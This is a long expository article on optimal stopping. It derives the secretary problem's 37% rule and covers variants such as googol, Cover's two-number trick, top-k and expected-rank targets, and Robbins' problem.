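Searches are short, and the data usually overwhelm a bad prior only after the seller has sold the house or spent a great deal on waiting. For example, a Dirichlet prior worth 20 imaginary offers still has four times the weight of the evidence after five real ones.

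Computation is a separate problem, because the searcher has to work out what she would do after every possible sequence of future offers. A Dirichlet prior reduces the work, since only how often each value has appeared matters, not the order. But with ten possible values, there are still about ten million possible sets of counts after 20 offers. Bayesians reply that computers can handle this and that some priors allow shortcuts. Lehrer and Li cite a closed-form solution by Talmain (1992) for the Dirichlet case. This reply is reasonable for a company with analysts, but weaker for a shopper, because a prior chosen to make the calculation manageable may no longer describe what she believes.

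The last difficulty is that Bayes' rule cannot update beliefs after an event to which the prior gave probability zero. Suppose the house seller with two possible markets gets an offer of €150,000, which she thought possible only in a weak market, and then one of €350,000, which she thought possible only in a strong one. Her prior gave this pair of offers probability zero, so Bayes' rule requires her to divide zero by zero and gives her no new beliefs on which to base a decision.

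A Bayesian would say that she should never have ruled out everything else. She can give a little probability to other markets, just as a Dirichlet prior can give every listed value a positive count. This removes the division by zero, but a very small probability can be nearly as bad as none. Recall the searcher who believed that values were uniform on [0, 1] when the true range was 0 to 0.75. Had she given the true range a probability of 1%, each offer would have multiplied its odds by 4/3. It would take 16 offers for her to think it as likely as not. At 0.02 each, those offers cost 0.32, more than half of the 0.577 that the best rule would have earned. (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove a more general result about how badly a Bayesian rule can do under another prior.)

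### Learning from repeated searches

Someone who searches the same market many times can form a prior from experience. A manager making her fiftieth hire, for example, has a good idea of what candidates are like. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) tested how fast people learn this way, using an online game that 6,537 people played a total of 48,336 times.

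Each player opened boxes containing different sums of money and won only by stopping at the largest sum in the whole set. Players were randomly assigned either 7 or 15 boxes and one of three distributions: most values low, most values high, or all values between $0 and $100 million equally likely. Both stayed the same from game to game. Players knew nothing about the distribution at the start and were not paid.

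Knowing the distribution helps a lot when the goal is to find the very best box. With 7 boxes, a player who knows it can win 62.2% of games, compared with 41.4% for a player who can use only ranks. With 15 boxes, the rates are 59.9% and 38.9%. In their first game, players did much worse than the best ranks-only rule. They matched it by about the second game and then improved by another 10 to 15 percentage points, ending within 5 to 10 points of the maximum for a player who knows the distribution. Most of the improvement came in the first few games. People who played at least seven games also improved, so weaker players dropping out can't fully explain the result.

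Players managed this despite misleading feedback. A player who passed up a box she should have taken could still win, and players who won this way were more likely to search too long in their second game. By the fifth game, this effect had disappeared.

Goldstein and colleagues compared six models of how players decided when to stop. In players' first games, the model that fit best was a "value oblivious" one, in which the chance of stopping depends on how many boxes the player has opened and not on the amount in the current box. A model with a separate cutoff for each box fit best from the second game on with 7 boxes, and from the third with 15. The optimal rule for a known distribution has the same form. In the 7-box game, the estimated cutoffs were close to the optimal ones after four games. A version of the 37% rule that allowed any number of boxes to be skipped never fit best.

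For comparison, *Learning When to Stop Searching* simulated a player with perfect memory who knows the optimal cutoffs as percentiles and has to learn only which sums of money they correspond to. This player reached the maximum win rate within seven games. Even this player isn't fully Bayesian, as a footnote to the manuscript explains. The statistician Bruce Hill proved in 1968 that no standard prior produces, after every observation, the seemingly reasonable belief that the next value is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between the values seen so far.

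Earlier experiments had found no such improvement. Campbell and Lee (2006) told players that values were spread evenly between 0 and 100, which left them nothing to learn about the distribution. The players didn't get better, even with extra feedback and cash rewards. However, the experiment may have missed quick early learning because it had only 12 to 14 people per condition and grouped the first 40 games together. Seale and Rapoport (1997) also found no improvement when they showed players only relative ranks. Those players had no values to remember from one game to the next, so they could never do better than the best ranks-only rule.

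## The secretary problem: finding the very best from ranks alone

A searcher who sees only relative ranks can never learn the value distribution, however long she searches. She can still try to pick the single best option, and her chance of succeeding is the same whatever the distribution is. This is the secretary problem, usually told as the story of an employer filling one secretarial post. Ferguson sets out its assumptions, which amount to these:

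1. There are *n* applicants, and the employer knows *n*.
2. They arrive in random order, with every order equally likely.
3. She can rank those she has interviewed, without ties, and uses nothing but these relative ranks.
4. She has no recall, so an applicant she rejects is gone.
5. She succeeds only if she hires the best of all *n*.

Interviews are free, so the only danger in waiting is that the best applicant may already have gone.

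The problem spread by word of mouth before it was published. Merrill Flood recalled presenting a "fiancé problem" at a conference in January 1950, and the statistician Frederick Mosteller heard a version in 1955 from Andrew Gleason, who said he had heard it from someone else. It first appeared in print in February 1960, in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, which credited it to Fox and Marnie. Lindley (1961) seems to have been the first to solve it in a scientific journal. Dynkin (1963) treated it as an application of the theory of Markov processes, and Gilbert and Mosteller (1966) extended it in many directions, including to searchers who know the value distribution. Ferguson (1989) concluded that nobody had yet solved the problem as Gardner posed it, because the player in that version sees actual numbers and no one had fully settled whether seeing them helps.

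### Deriving the 37% rule

An option that isn't a record is worse than one the searcher has already seen, so it can't be the best. She should therefore accept only records, unless she reaches the last option and has to take it.

If option *i* is a record, it is the best of all when the best option overall is among the first *i*, which has probability *i*/*n*. The relative ranks of the earlier options don't affect this probability, because in a random order option *i* is a record with probability 1/*i* however the options before it were arranged.

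If she passes over option *i* and plays as well as possible from then on, her chance of success can't increase with *i*, because at an earlier stage she could always ignore the next option and then do whatever she would have done later. Her chance of success from stopping at a record does rise through the search, so once stopping at a record is better than continuing, it stays better. The best rule therefore rejects the first *r* options and accepts the next record. If no record comes, she ends up with the last option.

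To find the probability of success, note that the best option is equally likely to be in any of the *n* positions. If it is among the first *r*, she has rejected it. If it is at a later position *i*, she gets it provided she hasn't already stopped, which means that the best of the first *i* − 1 options must be among the first *r*. That has probability *r*/(*i* − 1). Adding up over the positions gives

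*P*(*r*) = (*r*/*n*) Σ 1/(*i* − 1), summed from *i* = *r* + 1 to *n*,

or (*r*/*n*)(1/*r* + 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1)). With *r* = 0 she takes the first option and succeeds with probability 1/*n*.

Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e*, finds the best *r* by comparing neighbouring values. Rejecting one more option changes the success probability by

*P*(*r* + 1) − *P*(*r*) = (1/*n*)(1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1) − 1),

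so it pays as long as the sum 1/(*r* + 1) + … + 1/(*n* − 1) is greater than 1.

With ten options, 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9 is about 1.329, which is above 1, so rejecting a third option is worthwhile. The sum starting from 1/4 is about 0.996, just below 1, so rejecting a fourth option slightly lowers the chance of success. The best rule therefore rejects the first three options and succeeds with probability (3/10)(1/3 + … + 1/9) = 3349/8400, or about 39.9%.

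| Options rejected, out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the best | 10.0% | 28.3% | 36.6% | 39.9% | 39.8% | 37.3% | 32.7% | 26.5% | 18.9% | 10.0% |

When *n* is large, the sum 1/*r* + … + 1/(*n* − 1) is close to the natural logarithm ln(*n*/*r*). Writing *x* for the fraction rejected, *r*/*n*, the success probability approaches

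−*x* ln *x*.

The success probability, −*x* ln *x*, has slope −ln *x* − 1, which is zero at *x* = 1/e, or about 0.368, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. At that point −ln *x* equals 1, so the success probability is also 1/e. This is why 37% is both the share of options to reject and the chance of success.

The exact share matters little. A searcher who rejects the first quarter of the options, or the first half, still succeeds 34.7% of the time. Her chance doesn't shrink to zero as the number of options grows. If she rejects the first half, she is sure to succeed whenever the second-best option is in the first half and the best is in the second half, and that happens more than a quarter of the time.

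The continued-fraction convergents of 1/e, a standard sequence of increasingly close approximations, include 3/8, 4/11, 7/19 and 32/87. Sánchez Galán proved that when *n* is the denominator of one of these fractions, the numerator is the exact number of options to reject. The searcher should therefore reject the first seven of 19 options, or the first 32 of 87. Kepler had 11 candidates, so under this rule he would have rejected the first four, and the fifth, whom he eventually married, would have been the first he could accept.

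The odds algorithm, which the mathematician F. Thomas Bruss published in 2000, finds the same cutoff more quickly. The best option is the last record, so the searcher aims to stop there. Option *i* is a record with probability 1/*i*, so its odds of being a record are 1/*i* divided by 1 − 1/*i*, or 1/(*i* − 1). The searcher adds up these odds, starting from the last option and working backwards, until the total reaches 1. With ten options, the total reaches 1 at the fourth option, so the searcher accepts the first record from the fourth option onwards. The method works for stopping at the last "success" in any sequence of independent events with known probabilities, such as the last of a series of patients to respond to a treatment.

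The 1/e guarantee also extends to choosing several options. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Bérczi, Dughmi and colleagues, 2026) proves it for each member of the best set when the options are vectors and the chosen ones must be linearly independent. ChatGPT-6 Astra proposed a key argument in that proof. *As Easy as Rank One* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for every matroid, the general form of such constraints.

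### How the rule fails

The rule can fail in two ways. If the best option is in the rejected block, no later option can be a record, and the searcher has to take the last one. Otherwise, she may accept a record before the best option appears.

| Options | Rejected at the start | Gets the best | Best was in the rejected block | Accepts a record too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 43.3% | 40.0% | 16.7% |
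| 10 | 3 | 39.9% | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| 20 | 7 | 38.4% | 35.0% | 26.6% |
| 50 | 18 | 37.4% | 36.0% | 26.6% |
| 100 | 37 | 37.1% | 37.0% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 368 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |

In a long search, the searcher is left with the last option about as often as she gets the best one. That last option is a random pick from everything except the best, so with 100 options its rank averages 51, and it is as likely to be the worst as the second best. On average, she sees 2/e of the options, or about 74%, before she stops.

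A smaller rejected block makes this outcome rarer but increases her chance of accepting a record too soon. If she rejects only the first tenth of a long sequence, the best option is in that block 10% of the time, but she stops too soon 67% of the time, and her chance of getting the best falls to 23%.

The rule ends in an essentially random hire more than a third of the time, which few employers would be happy with. It is optimal only because of the fifth assumption, under which a random hire is no worse than hiring the runner-up. A searcher who only wants a high rank would do better with a different rule. Still, using relative ranks alone, the rule raises the chance of hiring the best of 100 applicants from 1% for a random pick to about 37%.

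### The same chance under every distribution

Now suppose the options have values drawn i.i.d. from a continuous distribution that the searcher doesn't know. Her chance of getting the best option with the rank rule is the same whatever the distribution.

Take three house offers that turn out to be €180,000, €210,000 and €390,000. Since each was a separate draw from the same distribution, they were equally likely to arrive in any of the six possible orders. That is true whether offers of €390,000 are common or one in a million. The distribution affects which three amounts appear, but not the order in which they come, and the relative ranks depend only on the order. (Continuity is needed only to rule out ties. If ties can occur, the searcher can break them by lot.)

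The rule's chance of finding the best option is therefore the same for every distribution. With ten options, it succeeds 39.9% of the time whether the housing market is strong, weak, or one where a single offer in a thousand is enormous. This holds even if the values are dependent or an opponent chooses them, as long as they arrive in random order. Cutoff rules designed for a known distribution don't have this guarantee.

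The ranks follow the same pattern whatever the distribution, so the searcher can't use them to learn about it. Even after a hundred relative ranks, she can't tell whether the best option so far is exceptional or merely the best of a poor lot. The guarantee also covers only the chance of getting the best option, although for non-negative values this implies a competitive ratio of at least 1/e.

### What knowing the distribution adds

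Gilbert and Mosteller also solved the problem for a searcher who sees the values and knows their distribution. Gnedin and Miretskiy point out in *Winning Rate in the Full-Information Best Choice Problem* that the uniform distribution on [0, 1] covers every continuous case, since success depends only on ranks. A searcher can convert each value into its percentile without changing which option is best.

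She should still accept only records, but now a record also has to be high enough. Suppose the current option is a record worth *x*. With one option left, stopping succeeds with probability *x* and waiting succeeds with probability 1 − *x*, so she should stop if *x* is at least 1/2. With two left, stopping succeeds if both fall short of *x*, which has probability *x*². If she waits and takes the next record, she succeeds when exactly one of the two beats *x*, and half the time when both do. The cutoff is where

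*x*² = 2*x*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *x*)²/2,

which gives 0.690. With three options left the cutoff is 0.776, and with four it is 0.825.

For the house seller with five buyers and offers spread evenly up to €400,000, this means refusing a first offer below about €330,000. If she wanted the highest expected price, she would accept €297,000. Aiming for the very best offer makes her choosier because a good price now counts for nothing if a later buyer offers more.

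When many options remain, the cutoff has a simple interpretation. With *k* left, a record worth *x* will be beaten by *k*(1 − *x*) later options on average. She should accept it if this number is below about 0.804, a constant usually written *c*. As the search gets longer, her chance of getting the best falls towards

e⁻ᶜ + (eᶜ − *c* − 1) ∫₁^∞ (e⁻ᶜˣ/*x*) d*x* ≈ 0.580.

Goldenshluger and Malinovsky (2026), in *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward*, describe Gilbert and Mosteller's solution as heuristic and credit Bojdecki (1978) and Samuels (1982) with rigorous treatments.

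| Options | Chance of the best from ranks alone | Chance of the best with a known distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 63.9% |
| 10 | 39.9% | 60.9% |
| 100 | 37.1% | 58.3% |
| Limit | 36.8% | 58.0% |

So in a long search, a searcher who has only ranks is about 21 percentage points less likely to pick the very best than one who knows the distribution. Even the searcher who knows the distribution fails 42% of the time, because she still doesn't know the values of later candidates.

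The extra 21 points depend on the distribution being right. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) notes that the known-distribution rule guarantees nothing if the searcher has the wrong one. Suppose she believes that offers go up to €400,000 when they stop at €200,000. Her cutoff is still €200,000 when only one buyer remains after the current one, so she refuses everyone before the last buyer, and her chance of getting the best offer is 1/*n*.

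### Seeing values from an unknown distribution

A third searcher, between these two, sees the actual values but doesn't know their distribution. Gardner's column posed this case as a game called googol, after the number 1 followed by a hundred zeros. One person writes a different positive number on each of *n* slips of paper, as large or small as they like, and shuffles the slips face down. The player turns them over one at a time and wins by stopping at the largest number.

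The player can ignore the numbers and use only their ranks, which gives her the success probability derived above. According to *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds* (Samuels, 1993), the solution in the March 1960 column assumed that she could do no better. Ferguson saw that this needed proof, because a rule that used the numbers might guarantee a higher probability whatever numbers the writer chose.

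Some ways of choosing the numbers help the player. If the writer always uses 1 to *n*, a player who knows this waits for *n* and always wins. If the writer draws the numbers independently from one fixed distribution and she finds out which, she can win at least 58% of the time. To limit her chance of winning to 1/e, the writer needs numbers that depend on one another, so that seeing some of them gives her no useful standard for judging the rest.

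### Cover's two numbers

With only two slips, seeing the actual numbers helps a little. The first slip is always the highest so far, so its relative rank gives no information, and every rule based on ranks wins exactly half the time. The statistician Thomas Cover described a way to do better. Before looking, the player picks a random threshold, for example from a normal distribution. She keeps the first number if it is at least as large as the threshold, and otherwise takes the second.

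There are two cases to consider. If the threshold is above both numbers or below both, she keeps or rejects the first number regardless of which it is, and wins half the time. If the threshold falls between them, she always wins, because she keeps the larger number if it comes first and rejects the smaller one if that comes first. If the threshold falls between the two numbers with probability *p*, she wins with probability

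(1 − *p*)/2 + *p* = 1/2 + *p*/2.

Suppose the numbers are 240 and 260 and her threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400. The threshold falls between them 5% of the time, so she wins 52.5% of the time. A normal distribution gives every interval some probability, so if she draws her threshold from one, she wins more than half the time against any two numbers.

Many people find this hard to believe, since one number from an unknown pair seems to carry no information about the other. But the writer can make *p* as small as they like, so the most the player can guarantee against every pair is still one half. *Guess the Larger Number* (Gnedin, 2016) shows this by first restricting the writer to whole numbers from 1 to *m* + 1. The writer picks a number *k* from 1 to *m* at random and writes *k* and *k* + 1. Unless the player sees 1 or *m* + 1, the hidden number is equally likely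 to be one higher or one lower, so she can only guess. Her best chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/(2*m*), and she can guarantee that much by choosing her threshold at random from 2 to *m* + 1. When *m* is 100, she wins 50.5% of the time. With no upper limit on the numbers, the writer can bring her chance as close to 50% as they like but never to exactly 50%, so the writer has no best strategy.

Gnedin also explains that the writer should choose numbers so that the one the player sees has a nearly even chance of being the larger. Widely spaced numbers can achieve this, contrary to the common idea that the writer should choose numbers close together. Closeness alone is not enough, because a writer who always uses 7 and 8 loses every time to a player who knows this.

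### More than two numbers

Ferguson showed that the writer can also keep the player's advantage as small as they like when there are more slips. The writer first draws a secret upper limit θ from a Pareto distribution, under which θ exceeds any number *t* ≥ 1 with probability *t*⁻ᵅ. Then they draw all *n* numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and θ. The writer makes α very small, which spreads θ over a vast range. With α = 0.01, θ is above 10³⁰ about half the time and above a googol one time in ten.

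Suppose the player knows all this and has turned over *j* slips, and that the largest number so far, *m*, is above 1. By Bayes' rule, her new distribution for θ is again a Pareto distribution, now starting at *m* and with α + *j* in place of α. The chance that none of the remaining numbers beats *m* comes out as

(α + *j*)/(α + *n*).

This formula doesn't contain *m*, so her chance of winning by stopping at the largest number so far is the same whether that number is 12 or 12 billion. When α is close to zero, that chance is almost exactly *j*/*n*, as in the secretary problem. The best she can do is to reject a block of slips and take the next record. Her only other advantage is the small chance that every number is below 1, and Ferguson counts all those cases as wins for her in the proof. With ten slips and α = 0.01, her chance of winning is at most 39.97%, compared with 39.87% from ranks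 alone.

The result also applies to a searcher who knows that values are i.i.d. but doesn't know their distribution, because Ferguson's numbers are i.i.d. once θ is fixed. Any rule's success probability, averaged over the possible limits θ, is at most slightly higher than the rank rule's, so for at least one θ the rule does no better than that average. A rule that uses the values may do well under many distributions, as experienced players in the box-opening game did, but it can't improve on the rank rule's guarantee.

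Ferguson left open whether the writer could remove the player's advantage entirely. Cover's argument shows that this is impossible with two slips. Samuels reports that Silverman and Nadas (1991) found a way to do it with three, using a modified distribution for θ. Gnedin (1994), in *A Solution to the Game of Googol*, then constructed numbers that remove the advantage for every *n* greater than two. Even a player who sees the value of each of these numbers and knows exactly how the writer produced them can do no better than with a rule based on ranks alone.

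Values become useful when the searcher knows enough about the form of their distribution. Samuels compares several cases. Knowing only that the values are uniform on an interval with unknown ends does not help, since the rank rule still gives the best guarantee. If she also knows that the interval has length 1, she can get the best option in 43.5% of long searches. For normally distributed values with a known spread and an unknown mean, the figure is 58.0%, the same as if she knew the mean from the start, because the early values let her estimate it well enough for the rest of the search.

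## Settling for a high rank

The 37% rule is meant for a searcher who counts even the second-best option as a failure. Suppose she counts more outcomes as success, but the rest of the problem stays the same.

### The best or the second best

Suppose the searcher is happy with either of the top two options. In a long search, let *t* be the fraction of the options she has seen. If the current option is the best so far, it is one of the overall top two if at least one of those two has appeared, which has probability 1 − (1 − *t*)², or 2*t* − *t*². If the current option is second best so far, both of the overall top two must have appeared, which has probability *t*².

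At *t* = 0.3 an option that is second best so far succeeds only 9% of the time, so she should refuse it. Late in the search she should take it. To find the point where this changes, suppose that from *t* onwards she takes the first option that ranks first or second so far. Either of the overall top two would qualify on arrival. If one of them arrives at a later point *u*, she is still searching only if the two best options before it both came before *t*, which has probability (*t*/*u*)². Adding this up over all later points, for both options, gives

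2 ∫ₜ¹ (*t*/*u*)² d*u* = 2*t*(1 − *t*).

So she should accept a second-best-so-far once *t*² is at least 2*t*(1 − *t*), which means from *t* = 2/3.

Before that point she takes only records. If she has seen a fraction *t* and waits, she may find a successful record before two-thirds. If no record comes by then, her chance is the 4/9 that the formula above gives at *t* = 2/3. Together these come to *t*² + 2*t* ln(2/(3*t*)). She should start accepting records when that has fallen to 2*t* − *t*², or when

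1 − *t* = ln(2/(3*t*)),

which gives *t* ≈ 0.347. Her overall chance of success is the value of 2*t* − *t*² at that point, about 0.574.

With ten options, she rejects the first three, takes a record if it comes fourth, fifth or sixth, and from the seventh on takes any option that ranks first or second so far. She succeeds 63.7% of the time, compared with 39.9% when only getting the best counts as success.

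| Outcome in a long search | 37% rule | Rule for the best or second best |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the best | 36.8% | 34.2% |
| Gets the second best | 13.5% | 23.1% |
| Gets either | 50.3% | 57.4% |
| Has to take the last option | 36.8% | 23.1% |

Counting the runner-up as a success raises the searcher's chance of success from 36.8% to 50.3%, even if she searches the same way. This is about two-thirds of the total improvement. Switching to the new rule adds another seven points and lowers her chance of choosing the very best by less than three points.

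Settling for a high rank helps because it widens the target. Lowering the target without widening it can reduce the chance of success. Someone who wants exactly the second-best option, and counts the best as a failure, succeeds less often than someone who wants the best. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019) describes the optimal rule for finding the second-best, which is to reject the first half of the options and then take the next one that ranks second so far. The chance of success tends to 1/4 as the number of options grows. For someone who wants exactly the median option, it tends to zero.

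### One of the best *k*

Gusein-Zade (1966) solved the problem for a searcher who wants any of the *k* best candidates. The optimal rule has *k* switching points. After the first, she accepts a candidate only if it is the best so far. After the second, she also accepts the second best so far, and so on. After the last, she accepts any candidate in the top *k* so far. Frank and Samuels (1980) computed the limiting success probabilities for a range of *k*.

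For a finite number of options, Gilbert and Mosteller gave the formulas for *k* = 2, and Quine and Law (1996) derived those for *k* = 3. Woryna (2016), in *The solution of a generalized secretary problem via analytic expressions*, found finite formulas for every *k*. These formulas give the switching points one at a time, starting from the last.

The table compares the best rule with a simpler rule with a single cutoff, after which the searcher accepts the first candidate in the top *k* so far. *Low-dimensional optimal stopping with rank-dependent loss* (Gnedin and Carreira, 2026) gives the success probabilities of both.

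| *k* | Share rejected at the start, best rule | Success, best rule | Success, single cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 57.4% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 33.0% | 79.9% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 86.0% | 66.9% |

Each extra acceptable rank removes a little under a third of the remaining failures. At the first switching point, *a*, the searcher is indifferent between taking a record and continuing, so her overall chance of success equals that of a record at *a*. Such a record fails only if all of the best *k* options are still to come, which has probability (1 − *a*)ᵏ. Because *a* stays near a third, the failure probability falls roughly like (2/3)ᵏ. Gnedin and Carreira confirm that the decay is exponential.

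The single cutoff does much worse because it applies one standard to the whole search. An option that is only the fifth best so far is a poor choice early on, so for *k* = 5 the searcher has to reject the first 67% of the options before she starts accepting. Her chance of success is *k* to the power −1/(*k* − 1), so her chance of failure shrinks only like (ln *k*)/*k*. Even with *k* = 100, she fails 4.5% of the time.

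### The lowest expected rank

Under a top-*k* target with *k* = 5, choosing the sixth-best option is as bad as choosing the worst. A searcher who cares about every difference in rank can instead minimize the expected rank of her choice, where the best option has rank 1. Lindley treated this problem heuristically in 1961, and Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels solved it in 1964.

Suppose option *i* ranks *j*th so far. The *i* options seen leave *i* + 1 gaps in the ranking, and each of the *n* − *i* unseen options is equally likely to fall into any of them. On average *j*(*n* − *i*)/(*i* + 1) of them will beat the current option, so its expected final rank is

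*j*(*n* + 1)/(*i* + 1).

Let *cᵢ* be the expected final rank if she refuses option *i* and continues optimally. If she refuses everything before the last option, she gets a random one, so *c*ₙ₋₁ = (*n* + 1)/2. Earlier values follow by working backwards. Option *i* is equally likely to have any relative rank from 1 to *i*, and she takes whichever is smaller, its expected final rank or *cᵢ*:

*c*ᵢ₋₁ = (1/*i*) Σ min(*j*(*n* + 1)/(*i* + 1), *cᵢ*), summed from *j* = 1 to *i*.

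For ten options, this gives an expected rank of 2.56.

| Position | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts an option ranked this high so far | None | 1st | 1st or 2nd | Top 3 | Top 5 | Any |

In a long search, write *V*(*t*) for the expected rank from continuing after a fraction *t*. An option ranked *i*th so far now has expected final rank *i*/*t*. During a short interval d*t*, an option with any particular relative rank arrives with probability d*t*/*t*. While she accepts the top *j* so far, *V* therefore satisfies

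*V*′(*t*) = (1/*t*) Σ (*V*(*t*) − *i*/*t*), summed from *i* = 1 to *j*,

and the solution has the form *Atʲ* + *j*/(2*t*) for some constant *A*. At the *j*th switching point, *tⱼ*, she is indifferent between continuing and taking an option ranked *j*th, so *V*(*tⱼ*) = *j*/*tⱼ*. The same holds at the next point with *j* + 1. Eliminating *A* leaves

*t*ⱼ₊₁/*tⱼ* = (1 + 2/*j*)^(1/(*j* + 1)).

The switching points approach 1, so multiplying all these ratios together gives 1/*t*₁, which is also her expected rank:

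1/*t*₁ = ∏ (1 + 2/*j*)^(1/(*j* + 1)) ≈ 3.87, over *j* = 1, 2, 3, …

She rejects the first 25.8% of the options, a figure that *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (2018) also reports. She then accepts an option only if it is the best so far, until she has seen 44.8% of them. She accepts either of the top two so far until 56.4%, and any of the top three until 64.1%.

The expected rank never exceeds this limit, however many options there are. On average, fewer than 2.9 options are better than the one she chooses, which is less than 3% of a hundred options and less than 0.0003% of a million. Her chance of getting the very best is only about one in four.

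A low average rank limits the chance of a very bad choice. When a searcher minimizes expected rank among 1,000 options, on average at most 2.87 options beat her choice, so the chance that 50 or more do is at most 2.87/50, or 5.7%. Under the 37% rule, that chance is about 35% and her average rank is about 186, because she often has to take the last option. The searcher who minimizes expected rank almost never reaches the last option in a long search, because she keeps lowering her standard until an option meets it.

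### Looking at fewer options first

All these rules begin with a long period of looking without choosing. Psychologists have argued that a searcher with a modest target can choose after a much shorter look. In *From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion* (1999), Todd and Miller studied the search for a spouse, starting from the secretary problem, in which candidates never refuse. They judged rules by several criteria because a real searcher has to live with her choice even when it isn't the best. On many of these criteria, rules that sample far fewer candidates outperformed the 37% rule. One such rule, "Try a Dozen", also works well across a wide range of candidate numbers, so the searcher doesn't need to know how many there will be.

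The effect is easy to calculate for a searcher who sees 100 options, rejects a fixed number at the start, and then takes the next option better than all earlier ones, or the last option if none is.

| Rejected at the start | Gets the best | Gets one of the top 10 | Gets one of the top 25 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.7% | 76.7% | 92.1% | 9.7 |
| 9 | 22.1% | 78.4% | 92.0% | 9.6 |
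| 12 | 25.9% | 81.2% | 90.6% | 9.9 |
| 14 | 28.0% | 81.7% | 89.2% | 10.4 |
| 37 | 37.1% | 66.3% | 72.0% | 20.0 |

A searcher who wants a top-ten option should reject the first 14 options, one who wants an option in the top quarter should reject the first 8, and one who wants the lowest average rank should reject the first 9. Rejecting the first dozen is close to the best for all three goals. With 1,000 options, rejecting a dozen still gives an average rank of about 45, much better than the 186 that the 37% rule gives.

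Bearden (2006), in *A New Secretary Problem with Rank-Based Selection and Cardinal Payoffs*, proved a similar result for values. His searcher learns only whether each option is a record, but her payoff is the value of the one she takes, and values are uniform on [0, 1]. She should start accepting records at about option number √*n*. With 100 options, she rejects the first nine and expects a value of 0.905, compared with 0.802 if she rejects the first 37. Maximizing expected value is the same as minimizing expected rank here, because under a uniform distribution expected value falls in equal steps from one rank to the next.

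However, these short sampling phases apply to searchers who accept only records, for whom a longer sample means a bigger risk of being stuck with the last option. A searcher who can relax her standard later faces less of that risk, so she can sample for longer. The best rule for expected rank rejects about a quarter of the options at the start, and its average rank stays below 3.9. With 100 options, the best record-only rule rejects 9% and has an average rank of 9.6. Settling for a high rank changes when she should lower her standard much more than when she should start choosing.

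Todd and Miller also found that both the 37% rule and "Try a Dozen" do very badly when the candidates are choosing too, except for searchers whom nearly everyone wants.

### A top share of the whole distribution

A dozen goes a long way for a reason that doesn't depend on the number of options. Suppose values are i.i.d. draws from a continuous distribution that the searcher doesn't know, and she has recall. She wants a value in the top fraction ε of the distribution, not of the options she happens to see. Each draw misses with probability 1 − ε, so the chance that at least one of *n* draws succeeds is

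1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

She then takes the best one she has seen. The formula is the same for every continuous distribution, because a draw from any of them has a 5% chance of landing in its top 5%. If values can tie, the chance of success is at least what the formula gives, counting values that tie with the boundary as successes. Twelve draws give a 72% chance of at least one in the top tenth and a 97% chance of at least one in the top quarter.

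| Target | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 29 | 44 |
| Top 5% | 59 | 90 |
| Top 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Top 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

So 59 draws give her a 95% chance of finding an option in the top 5%, even if she knows nothing else about the distribution. She knows in advance how often this plan works, though she can't tell whether it has worked for her.

No fixed number of draws gives a good chance of finding the highest possible value under every distribution. For any number of draws *N*, the highest value may come up only once in every 100*N* draws on average, which makes the chance of seeing it within *N* draws at most 1%. Aiming for something close to the highest value doesn't help, since every other value may be far lower. The target fixes the chance that a draw lands in the top 5%, but the chance of drawing the highest value depends on the unknown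 distribution and can be arbitrarily small.

This argument depends on recall. Without it, a searcher with an unlimited supply of options could use 59 of them as a sample and then take the next one that beats them all. But the chance that this takes more than *m* further draws is 59/(59 + *m*), which falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite. If she relaxes her standard slightly and takes the next option that beats the second best in her sample, the average wait is 59 draws.

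### Knowing the distribution

A searcher who sees values and knows their distribution can also judge each option against those still to come. For long searches, Gnedin and Carreira compared such a searcher with one who sees only ranks.

| Wants one of the best | Ranks only, best rule | Known distribution, one fixed cutoff | Known distribution, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 51.7% | 58.0% |
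| 2 | 57.4% | 72.6% | 80.1% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 79.9% | 89.8% | 95.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

To get one of the best two of 100 options, a searcher using the fixed cutoff takes the first option in the top 2% of the distribution, ignoring earlier options and how many remain. This crude rule still beats the best possible rule based on ranks alone. Accepting either of the top two, instead of only the best, raises her chances by about 21 percentage points with ranks alone and 22 when she knows the distribution.

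Minimizing the expected rank with a known distribution is much harder. This is called Robbins' problem, after the statistician Herbert Robbins, who presented it at a conference in 1990 and said he would like to see it solved before he died. He died in 2001 without seeing a solution. F. Thomas Bruss recounts this history in *Mathematical intuition, deep learning, and Robbins' problem* (2024).

The problem is difficult because every option she has passed over still affects whether she should stop. Suppose there are four options and she is looking at the third, which is at the 50th percentile. The first two were at the 60th and 10th percentiles. If she stops, one earlier option beats her choice and the last will beat it half the time, so her expected rank is 2.5. If she waits, she gets the last option, and each earlier one beats it with a probability equal to its own percentile, so her expected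 rank is 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 2.2. She should therefore wait. If the poor option had been at the 45th percentile instead of the 10th, the third option would still rank second of the three, but waiting would give 2.55, so she should stop.

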